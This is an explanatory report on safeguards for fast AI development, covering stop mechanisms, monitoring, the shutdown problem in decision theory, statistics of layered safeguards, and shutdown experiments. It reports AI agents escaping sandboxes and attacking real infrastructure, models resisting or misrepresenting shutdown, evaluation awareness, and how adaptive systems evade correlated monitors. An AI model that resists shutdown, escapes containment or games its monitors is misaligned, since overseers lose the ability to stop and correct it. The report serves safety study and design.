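# Safeguards for fast AI development: which levers and stop mechanisms exist, and how far they can be trusted

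## What the guardrails are and what they must do

Guardrails are safeguards that a developer builds into a model, the software around it or the developer's own working procedures to prevent or limit harmful behaviour. Examples include training a model to stop when told to and a system that cuts it off from the network. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, release new ones every few months. These models increasingly work as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as code execution or web access. The central question is whether and how a developer can keep up that pace while avoiding incidents that destroy trust in it.

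A trust-breaking incident is an event in which a system acts outside what its developer led users, third parties or the public to expect, and confidence in the developer suffers. In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI hosting company. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for "extreme caution". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* also reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference (running a trained model to produce output) a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Full-throttle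 deployment means use of this kind at the largest scale and speed a developer runs, with many agents working at once and new models following closely.

Speed and safeguards conflict, but only up to a point. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, observes that doubts about the reliability and security of agents already hold back their adoption. A developer that loses a month to safeguards may therefore partly make up for the delay by gaining customers.

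### Where a safeguard can act

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of data and then refines it, increasingly with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for outcomes such as a program that works. In RL on agent tasks, the model runs code and uses tools. It is therefore acting on real computers months before the public sees it, and the sandbox around it has to hold from the start. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new network controls under which one compromised workload should not by itself open a path to the internet. During training, the developer can also change what it rewards to discourage deception or unauthorised access.

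The next stage, testing, is in one respect more exposed, because evaluators often switch safeguards off so that a test doesn't understate what the model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives agents under test access to the open internet and disables some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) discloses that agents in one such evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. With the filters off, safety depends entirely on the sandbox and the monitors (systems, often other models, that review activity and raise alerts). A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a weakness known as evaluation awareness.

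Developers then use new models themselves, usually before anyone else does, and this internal use should count as a separate stage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sessions, and then restored limited access.

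At release, the developer decides who gets the model and with what restrictions. The decision can rest on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Someone also needs the authority to block a release. Zico Kolter, who leads OpenAI's safety committee, said that it can request a delay until the company has put certain mitigations in place. Fortune (2025) reported that he declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release. After release, a developer can withdraw a model that it hosts, but it cannot recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download.

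### Five families of safeguard

The simplest safeguard is to train the model to stop when asked. This behaviour is part of the model, so it needs no extra infrastructure wherever the model runs. But it depends on the cooperation of a system that someone wants to stop because it is misbehaving. Researchers call it shutdown non-compliance when a model continues, delays or refuses after a genuine request to stop. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown. Written instructions have the same limit. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations not to rely on prompting alone, as Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*.

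External stop systems don't need the model's cooperation. They end its process, refuse its requests for further output, close its network connections or revoke its credentials. The term "stop mechanism" covers both these systems and asking the model to stop, and much of the disagreement about stopping AI comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about the other.

Limits on capability and access work before anything has gone wrong. The basic rule is least privilege: an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. An agent that reviews invoices, for example, does not need permission to pay them. The NCSC sets out four levels of network access, from no restriction to a locally hosted model with no outside connection. Classifiers, small models that label requests or outputs so that the surrounding software can block dangerous ones, are also limits of this kind. A limit that people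 can adjust while the system is in use is a lever. A major advantage of limits is that they work even when nobody has noticed a problem. But they also make a system less useful, since an agent with no network access cannot do work that requires it.

With staged release, a developer gives a model to small or vetted groups first and widens access as evidence accumulates. Rollback means withdrawing a model or update and restoring the earlier version. Perez's account of June 2026 includes examples of both. Anthropic had released one model in two forms: Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, and Claude Fable 5 for the public, with classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days after the public launch, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for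 foreign nationals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The interruption would have been much smaller if it could have suspended only the users the order covered. Anthropic restored the models in stages up to July 1, after training a classifier against the bypass that had prompted the order.

The last guardrail is monitoring that triggers a halt. Logs alone do not qualify, because people may not read them until it is too late to stop the model. In the system OpenAI describes, detectors read the model's internal activity at every token (the small unit of text a model produces), more expensive automated investigators examine suspicious cases, and the system pages staff about the most serious ones. The Australian Signals Directorate goes further and recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it does something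 unexpected.

Most real arrangements combine several of these safeguards, which can fail together. If the monitor and the stop system depend on the same network, a fault in that network disables both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it limits how much reassurance the number of safeguards can provide.

### From noticing to undoing

Every stop depends on the same five steps, in order. A person or a system must detect the problem, a person or an automatic rule must decide to act, the activity must halt, its spread must end, and people must repair the damage. Public discussion of "kill switches" is mostly about the halt, which is probably the easiest step.

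An opinion article in Gulf News describes a company's AI agent sending a wrong payment instruction to another system. Suppose a monitor flags it. OpenAI's August 2026 rule for its own research systems indicates how long a response can take, even at a company that treats the matter as urgent. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. For the highest-priority alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, an hour passes before anyone pauses the activity, which is ample time for a payment to go through.

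People can fail to decide to stop a machine even when the danger is visible. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a transit station near Boston, where a man fell on an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Pressing that button requires no permission or expertise, while deciding to stop an AI system usually requires both. Perez argues that the law has mostly failed to settle who may stop which systems, and on what evidence.

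If someone stops the agent, the payment system will still carry out the payment instruction it has already received. The same gap exists at the scale of a whole laboratory. OpenAI's Control Room, a stop system announced in November 2026, blocks a job's model output within 35 seconds while the job's own code keeps running, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026). Staff therefore also have to contain the agent's effects by revoking its credentials, looking for other agents it has started and finding scheduled work that will run without it. According to the NCSC, "pulling the plug" may require cutting network access and the link between the agent and the infrastructure that runs its model, as well as ending the agent's process.

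To undo the damage, the business then has to find out whether the payment is pending, completed or can still be cancelled, and correct any records that the agent changed. If it restarts the agent before finishing those checks, the agent may send the same instruction again. Perez notes that current legal provisions on stopping AI almost entirely neglect reopening, although in the Fable 5 case reopening took longer than the stop.

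### The Singapore Consensus on interruptibility

The fullest statement of what a stop should achieve is in the Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents. The eighth of its ten principles, interruptibility, requires that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. A stop button alone would not meet this requirement, because operators must also be able to correct an agent in the middle of a task without losing the work, and to undo actions it has already taken, such as sending a payment.

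Bengio and colleagues ask developers to place these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, the cycle in which the model reads its situation, plans and acts. An instruction such as "stop if the operator says so" enters that loop as text, which the model weighs along with the rest of its input. The operating system, by contrast, enforces permissions outside the loop. The report cites Singapore's guidance for agents, which recommends running kill switches on a separate control layer that the agent cannot reach.

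They also want intervention in graduated steps, from throttling and pausing through isolation to full termination. One of their examples, a framework from IBM, begins by slowing the rate at which an agent can call its tools and ends with a switch that shuts the agent down with no recovery. The practical argument for graduated steps is that people hesitate to take drastic measures on weak evidence. Slowing an agent down for ten minutes does little harm if the alarm is false, so an operator can do it early. Developers build the mechanisms, the organisations that deploy agents set the thresholds for using these mechanisms, and whoever controls the execution environment must revert the agent's effects when necessary.

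The principle describes where the stated practices of companies and governments converge, but the report does not measure how well those practices work. Its controls address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. They do not address the hardest case, an agent that works exactly as its developer built it but still pursues the wrong goal, and the companion report states that this case is outside its scope.

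### Six tests of a safeguard

Comparing safeguards as different as a trained disposition and a network switch requires common measures.

*Coverage* is the share of a system's activity that the safeguard reaches. Even a monitor that works perfectly misses everything outside its scope. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor all training and inference that used tools.

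*Speed* is the time from the start of the harmful activity to the end of its effects. Developers tend to quote only the delay between the order to stop and the halt, which leaves out the time spent noticing the activity and deciding to stop it.

The *failure rate when called on* is the number of times a safeguard fails divided by the number of times it is actually needed. Small samples give only a rough estimate of it. If a stop works in all of *n* independent drills, its true failure probability *p* could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, the value at which a perfect record has a 5% chance of occurring, (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. After a hundred perfect drills, the failure rate could therefore still be about 3%. That may be tolerable for a single agent, but with 1,200 agents at once, the number in OpenAI's July test, it would leave 36 running on average. If the failures share a cause, this average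 is misleading, because the stop may work on all the agents or on none.

The fourth test is *behaviour when the safeguard itself breaks*. A fail-closed design stops activity, while a fail-open design lets it continue unprotected. Fail-closed is safer, but every fault in the safeguard then interrupts research or service, which is more disruptive the faster work is moving.

*Reversibility* is the extent to which people can restore the earlier state after they intervene. They can usually restore a changed customer record from a backup, and they may be able to reverse a settled payment, but they cannot make a leaked password file secret again.

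*Cost to progress* covers computing power, delay, lost usefulness and false alarms. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its safeguards. A monitor that halts work too readily will do well on speed, but its users will soon want to turn it off.

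### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical work can show that a safeguard must fail or hold under stated assumptions. It helps rule out bad designs, but it cannot establish whether real models satisfy those assumptions.

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) uses controlled experiments to test whether a signal placed in an agent's environment can halt it during a malicious task. With no signal, an agent running on GPT-5.2 completed 37.8% of the attacks, and one running on Grok-4.3 completed 92.7%; only the models' own refusals stopped the rest. With the most effective signal, the conditional success rate of the stop reached 98.11% for one agent set-up on Grok-4.3 and 82.76% for a different set-up on GPT-5.2. The success rate therefore varies with the model and the software around it, and the paper limits its claim of feasibility to models that already have safety training. Such experiments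 also become outdated quickly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the results of current agent evaluations can change with minor differences in wording, and that these evaluations only partly reflect real conditions.

Incident reports come closest to showing how safeguards perform at full scale and speed, because they record what safeguards did when someone needed them. They are few, and their circumstances are often unusual. The AISI case, for example, happened under deliberately permissive conditions that no public product shares. Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify a larger set of harmful incidents and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained. But such a collection will undercount successes, because a stop that works early enough leaves no harm to report.

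Developers' own engineering accounts are often the only source on how a safeguard works internally. They give design details that no outsider could supply, but the developer chooses what to include. The 35-second limit of Control Room, for instance, is OpenAI's own figure. Records of cost and delay are harder to embellish, since faking a paused training run would be expensive. They show that a company was willing to pay for safety on a given occasion, but not whether the spending made anything safer.

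Outside assessors have less reason than developers to overstate how well a safeguard works, but they depend on the developer for access and seldom see a system under its full working load. Independent testing of emergency shutoffs is still mostly at the planning stage. An executive order by California Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts for recommendations on shutoffs for the most advanced models and on independent checks of whether those shutoffs work.

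## Theory: whether a capable system accepts being stopped, and what layers of safeguards add

A model is easier to stop if it has no reason to resist, and researchers call the task of building such a model the shutdown problem. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, sets three requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, it tries neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing, and it otherwise pursues its goals competently. The competence requirement makes the problem hard. It also matters commercially, because if the only agents that accept shutdown are useless, developers may build useful agents that don't. In this literature, words such as "want" and "prefer" describe how an agent behaves and imply nothing about an inner life.

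### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-preservation is a subgoal of most objectives, so an agent can pursue it without having a survival instinct. The AI researcher Stuart Russell makes the same point with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose an agent has to move a company's database to a new server, and it can choose between a plan that lets an operator halt the job halfway and one that doesn't. If the agent counts only completed moves, the second plan scores higher.

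Nate Soares and three colleagues turned this concern into a formal problem in 2015. They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. They then looked for a way to adjust an agent's objective so that the agent would allow shutdown but otherwise behave as before. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that this approach can at best make an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. This is weak protection, because even a small advantage to either option would decide the agent's choice.

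In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that arguments like Omohundro's leave out premises. Staying switched on may help an agent achieve one goal, but an agent can have many goals, and one of them may be a respect for human wishes that outweighs the rest. Thorstad considers shutdown as a defence against existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. Such a catastrophe would badly set back most goals, so an agent would need unusual goals to continue towards it.

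That last point is much weaker for ordinary trust-breaking incidents. An agent that ignores a stop request for ten minutes to finish a software update sets back few of its other goals, though its developer may still lose customers. But Thorstad's point about multiple goals holds at any scale, so we cannot predict from the self-preservation argument alone how often a given model will resist.

### The off-switch game

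Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions that give an agent a positive reason to keep its off switch working. In their game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human. The robot aims to maximise value for the human but does not know *U*, which may be negative. It can act without consulting the human, which yields *U*, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

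A human who always chooses correctly allows the action only when *U* is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. A robot that doesn't wait has to decide based on the average *U* alone, which is worth max(E[*U*], 0). Waiting is never worse, because max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0. It is strictly better whenever the robot believes *U* could be either positive or negative.

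Suppose the robot believes *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. If it waits, the human allows the action if *U* is +10 and blocks it if *U* is −10, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Real operators make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice at rate *p*, whatever the stakes, waiting is worth 0.6(1 − *p*)(10) + 0.4*p*(−10) = 6 − 10*p*. This beats the 2 from acting only if *p* is below 0.4. If the robot is instead 99% sure that its action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10*p*, so the robot waits only for a human who errs less than 1% of the time. When gains and losses are equal in size, as here, the robot waits only if the human's error rate is lower than the robot's own estimate of its chance of being wrong.

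| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Gain if good, loss if bad | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Robot waits if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10, 10 | 2 | 6 − 10*p* | 0.40 |
| 99% | 10, 10 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*p* | 0.01 |
| 99% | 10, 100 | 8.9 | 9.9 − 10.9*p* | 0.09 |

In the last row, the bad outcome is a loss of 100 instead of 10, and the same confident robot will tolerate an error rate of about 9%. An agent that gives rare disasters their proper weight therefore has more reason to wait.

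The kind of mistake the operator makes also matters. For the robot in the middle row, almost all the harm from human mistakes comes from stopping good actions, and it has no reason to wait if the operator wrongly stops slightly more than 1% of them. OpenAI deliberately accepts some mistaken stops by pausing activity after its highest-priority alerts unless staff can quickly show that the alert is false. That is probably the right policy for the people involved, but in this model it also weakens the agent's incentive to cooperate.

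Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving picture of human error, in which people err mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, its incentive to wait is

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human lets an action of value *U* proceed, and the slope *π*′ measures how strongly that decision responds to the action's value. *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's incentive to defer therefore grows with its uncertainty and the human's good judgement, and shrinks as the expected loss from arbitrary interference rises. In the original paper's example of when deferring would be wrong, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the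 Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error. It finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, and describes the original paper's assumptions about beliefs and errors as typically unrealistic.

A designer might make the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants to secure its cooperation, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this reduces the value the robot produces, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also identify a serious limitation, which is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U* in the game. If other sources exist, the robot may do better by disabling the switch, learning what it needs elsewhere and then deciding for itself. An agent with web access has many such sources. They defend the game as deliberately abstract, like the Prisoner's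 Dilemma, and expect its central lesson about uncertainty to carry over to messier settings.

### Interrupting an agent that is still learning

The off-switch game takes the robot's beliefs as given, but developers also have to stop agents during training, when a stop can reinforce the wrong behaviour. If an interrupted attempt earns less reward, reinforcement learning favours whatever makes interruptions rarer, which might be better behaviour or behaviour that operators are less likely to notice.

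*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) treats an interruption as a forced change to the agent's policy (the rule by which it selects actions). It shows that, with some limits on how often interruptions occur, "off-policy" learning methods still arrive at the best policy for the original reward. An off-policy method estimates how well the best policy would do even while the agent is following a different one, so a forced stop need not count against the action that came before it. On-policy methods learn from what the agent actually did, including during interruptions, so they do not get this protection automatically.

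The main objection is that the guarantee covers only what the agent learns. The best policy for the original reward could still include disabling the off switch, if the agent is able to do so and gains by it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the two results complementary: theirs shows when the best policy allows a stop, and Orseau and Armstrong's shows when a stop leaves learning undisturbed. A developer needs both. A similar precaution is to leave interrupted attempts out of the reward calculation, although the developer then loses the chance to train against the behaviour that prompted the stop.

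### Thornley's theorems

Thornley asks which assumptions about an agent lead it to interfere with its shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects someone to press it with probability *g*. The agent can also try to prevent the press, which lowers the probability to *f*, or try to cause it, which raises the probability to *h*.

According to his First Theorem, an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers the opposite outcome will try to cause it. Most of the theorem's conditions are standard in decision theory. For example, the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers *X* to *Y* and *Y* to *Z*, it prefers *X* to *Z*), and it prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. The least familiar condition is that the agent cares only about the final outcome, not about whether it tampered with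 the button to get there.

The other two theorems explain why this result is likely to apply to useful agents. An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often prefer one state of the button to the other. An agent patient enough to be useful will make sacrifices now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice. This is a problem for developers, because agents need patience for the long tasks that make them valuable.

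Thornley presents the theorems as a guide to solutions. To be sure that an agent will not interfere with its shutdown button, developers must make it violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. For each condition, he asks whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether the violation would help. After a first look, he finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes.

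Thorstad replies that the First Theorem overlooks what happens when somebody asks the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something it has found, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked. The request is evidence that continuing could be dangerous, and an agent that cares about human wishes will not treat tampering after a request as equivalent to complying.

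Both halves of this reply need support. The argument from evidence uses the reasoning of the off-switch game and shares its weakness, which is that a very confident agent learns little from an operator it considers error-prone. The argument from caring about human wishes assumes that training has produced an agent that cares about them. Thornley doubts that developers can count on this, because they may reward the wrong behaviour, the agent may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, and nobody can yet check which lesson it learned. Thorstad grants that training will be imperfect, but thinks an imperfect agent is still very different from one that ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe. His dog, he notes, does not always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me". Thorstad's demand for more evidence seems fair for extreme outcomes, but a developer worried about its reputation also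 has to care about the smaller lapses he concedes.

### Agents with incomplete preferences

Thornley's own solution drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) defines a trajectory as one possible "life" of the agent, ending in shutdown. The agent should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers *X* to *Y* if it always chooses *X*, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

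This differs from ordinary indifference. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No set of numerical scores can represent this pattern, because pistachio's score would have to equal two different numbers. An indifferent agent starts to prefer a longer life as soon as that life becomes slightly better, whereas Thornley's agent doesn't, however large the improvement.

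Together with some further conditions, this implies that the agent acts as if it were certain that it can't affect when it is shut down. Even an agent whose only goal was to make paperclips would then use no resources to delay its shutdown. To train such an agent, developers give it less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, and prevent it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. The agent then gets the most reward by varying the length at random.

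Decision theorists commonly object that a series of trades can leave an agent with incomplete preferences paying for something it could have had for free. A capable agent might therefore fill in its missing preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but an engineer only needs the agent to be able to do it.

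Thorstad's objection concerns performance. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where an agent can sometimes extend the game by pressing a button. Thorstad reports that the agents came close to the best possible scores for neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is −Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*), summed over the possible game lengths *l*, and it is highest when the agent makes every length equally likely. Usefulness compares the number of coins collected with the highest expected number that any policy could achieve in a game of the same length.

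An agent can score perfectly on those measures and still miss out on a large reward. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long game offers 100. An agent that picks the length at random and then plays perfectly gets full marks for both Neutrality and Usefulness, but it averages 50.5 coins. An ordinary agent would extend the game and collect 100. Thorstad notes that this gap can grow without limit, and that Cullen and colleagues know their Usefulness measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

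Whether the trade-off is worthwhile probably depends on the job. If the operator decides how long an agent runs, the agent's neutrality about its running time does little harm. It is a bigger drawback for an agent whose work includes keeping a service running, including its own process. Thornley recommends the method as a third line of defence, in case training produces neither an agent that does what people want nor one that reliably avoids resisting them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines his approach with that of the off-switch game. It adds a shutdown instruction to a general model of an AI that assists a human without fully knowing what the human wants.

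### An agent that wants to shut down

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes making shutdown the AI's primary goal. Earlier researchers had explored this idea. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), for example, describes an agent that heads for shutdown as soon as it can. Such an agent would do no work, so Conitzer makes shutdown difficult and gives the AI a secondary goal, such as being helpful, to pursue while it cannot shut down.

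The design has two sandboxes, one inside the other, with a simple shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any capability its designers consider dangerous also gives the AI a quick way to reach the button. For instance, if they fear unrestricted web access, they can set up a website that shuts the AI down the first time it visits, and tell the AI about it. An AI that gained that access would use it to shut itself down.

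Conitzer gives an informal proof, based on four assumptions, that developers following this scheme would never create a dangerous AI. For every dangerous set of capabilities, a weaker set must be enough to leave the inner sandbox. Developers must build and fully evaluate a system at that intermediate level before trying a stronger one. That system must leave the inner sandbox and press the button immediately. The developers must then not build anything stronger.

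In fast development, frequent releases with small gains in capability make it more likely that a system at the intermediate level will appear first, but only if each evaluation finishes before the next model arrives. Stopping afterwards is harder. Conitzer worries that developers will respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox until the AI goes back to work, which would defeat the purpose of the shutdown. He also describes a case in which people rely on a system for years before it reaches the button. Its users would then see a catastrophic outage, even though the safeguard had worked as designed.

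The most immediate objection is that an AI may not pursue the goal in its instructions. Conitzer points out that a language model's prompt is only one influence on its output. A model trained to complete every objective might postpone its shutdown until it had finished the secondary task. He answers that developers can add the scheme to other safeguards, so it does not have to work alone. Even if they overlook one dangerous capability, the model may use a different one to open the inner sandbox first. This is a reason to investigate the scheme but not to relax other safeguards, and Conitzer himself warns against false confidence.

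### How well the models fit language-model agents

Most of these theoretical models assume an agent with settled preferences that picks whatever serves them best, which describes language-model agents only loosely. Thornley's behavioural definition of preference avoids guesses about what goes on inside a language model, but it is too coarse for measuring one. Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so under this definition a model that stops in 99 of 100 runs and one that stops in 50 both lack a preference about stopping, though the difference would matter a great deal to an operator.

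Theorists also disagree about how far training carries over to new situations. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár analysed an agent whose training does not determine its behaviour in unfamiliar states at all, and treated every reward function that fits the training as equally likely. If such an agent meets a new situation where one option leads to shutdown and many others let it continue, most of those reward functions favour continuing. Thorstad considers the starting assumption implausible for current models, which generalise from what they have learned, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. But he takes seriously the narrower worry that training contains too few examples of shutdown requests, which developers can correct by adding more.

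The off-switch game also leaves out the question of whether a request is authentic. The human in the game is always the legitimate operator, but a working agent reads files and web pages where anyone could have written "stop". For the agent, a forged request is equivalent to a mistaken one, so frequent forgeries raise *p* and weaken the case for deferring. A way to verify requests should help, but in *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that some agents carried on even after confirming that a request was genuine, citing unfinished work. This resembles the behaviour Omohundro predicted, but it could equally be a habit of finishing tasks that the models learned in training.

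*Human Control* (2023) distinguishes an agent's decision to obey from shutdown itself, which requires that any subagents have stopped too. An agent that has started five others can sincerely comply and still leave all five running.

The theory is more useful to developers as a design guide than as a forecast. It gives reasons to keep agents uncertain about their objectives, to avoid mistaken stops and to be careful about how training treats interruptions, but it gives no failure rate for any actual model. Perez reviewed roughly 130 sources and found real progress on the problem of resistance but no robust solution. Developers therefore have to assume that a model will sometimes not comply when told to stop, and have other safeguards in place.

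### What extra layers add

Suppose harmful actions have to get past three layers of safeguards, each of which misses 10% of them. If the layers fail independently, the share that gets through is 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1%.

If a tenth of each layer's failures are common-cause failures that hit all three layers together, one percentage point of each layer's 10% failure rate is shared and the other nine remain independent. The share of harmful actions that gets through is then 0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107, or about 1.1%. Out of 10,000 harmful actions, the three layers now miss about 107 instead of 10, and the common cause accounts for 100 of the 107.

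Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce the 107 only to about 101. With three layers and the same 10% miss rate, halving the shared part of the failures would reduce it to about 59. Developers who can fund only one improvement will usually gain more by separating their existing layers, for instance by giving the external stop system its own network and credentials, than by adding another layer that relies on the same equipment.

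Layers can also fail together without sharing any equipment, because some harmful actions are hard for every safeguard to recognise. If 90% of harmful actions are easy cases that each layer misses 1% of the time, and 10% are hard cases that each layer misses 91% of the time, then each layer misses 10% overall. But three layers together let through 0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.91³ ≈ 0.075, or 7.5%, which is 75 times the 0.1% that three independent layers would let through. Monitors built from similar language models seem especially likely to miss the same actions.

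Both calculations assume that the mix of harmful actions stays fixed, but a system that adapts can change it. If it learns which attempts the safeguards block, it will make fewer of those and more of the others. In the last example, this raises the share that gets through from 7.5% towards 75%. Reinforcement learning can produce the same shift without the system intending it, because training strengthens whatever earned reward, including harmful shortcuts that no safeguard caught.

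Running many agents increases the risk. Even if each harmful attempt has only the optimistic 0.1% chance of succeeding, when 1,200 agents make one independent attempt each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. Perez argues that the law should treat failure in complex, tightly coupled systems as normal and require safeguards for when the stop itself fails. This calculation supports that view even for a developer whose individual safeguards are good.

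### What a clean test record can show

Developers have to estimate these failure rates from tests, and the best safeguards are the hardest to measure because they rarely fail. If a safeguard passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

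By the rule, 30 tests of a single layer without a failure bound its miss rate at about 10%. A developer could run 30 such tests on each of three layers, assume the layers fail independently, and multiply the results to claim a combined miss rate of 0.1% from only 90 tests. Supporting that claim without assuming independence would take about 3,000 tests of all three layers together, with no failures. Separate tests also cannot reveal a common cause of failure, because it shows up only when the layers run together.

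The tests also have to be independent of one another. In *ShutdownMod*, four of the seven models never failed to comply in 3,000 trials each on recorded conversations between developers and a coding agent. If those trials were independent, the rule of three would bound each model's failure rate at 0.1%. But the 3,000 trials came from only 50 conversations, each tested with six versions of the request at ten positions. If trials from the same conversation tend to have the same outcome, the effective number of tests could be as low as 50, and the bound as high as 6%.

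Biyani and colleagues account for this dependence by resampling whole tasks when they calculate their margins of error. But when a model never fails, there are no failures to resample. In a different set of their trials, a model with no failures in 300 responses gets a range of 0.0% to 0.0%. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%, even if all 300 responses were independent.

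Evaluation awareness weakens the bound further. If a model recognises a fraction *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those, only the other *n*(1 − *r*) tests are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the bound becomes 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)). If it recognises 90% of 3,000 clean tests, only 300 count, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises all of them, the tests give no bound.

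No one can determine *r* from the test results, because a model that behaves well throughout produces the same results whether or not it recognised the tests. More realistic tests should lower *r*. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were significantly less likely to recognise tests built from real developer conversations than tests built from standard benchmarks. This is only indirect evidence, because the tested model may not recognise the same tests as the judges.

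A clean record also applies only to the system that produced it. Further training can change how a model responds to a stop request, and a new model may behave differently. A developer that releases a model every three months and wants a bound of 0.1% for each would need 3,000 independent tests per release that the model does not recognise as tests. Automation makes it feasible to run that many tests, but does not ensure that they are independent or hard to recognise.

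## Experiments on whether models stop when told

Experiments can measure how often particular models fail to stop, which theory cannot. The first shutdown tests to attract wide attention came in 2025 from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models, particularly OpenAI's o3, interfered with the shutdown and kept working, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown.

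### The Palisade tests and the replies

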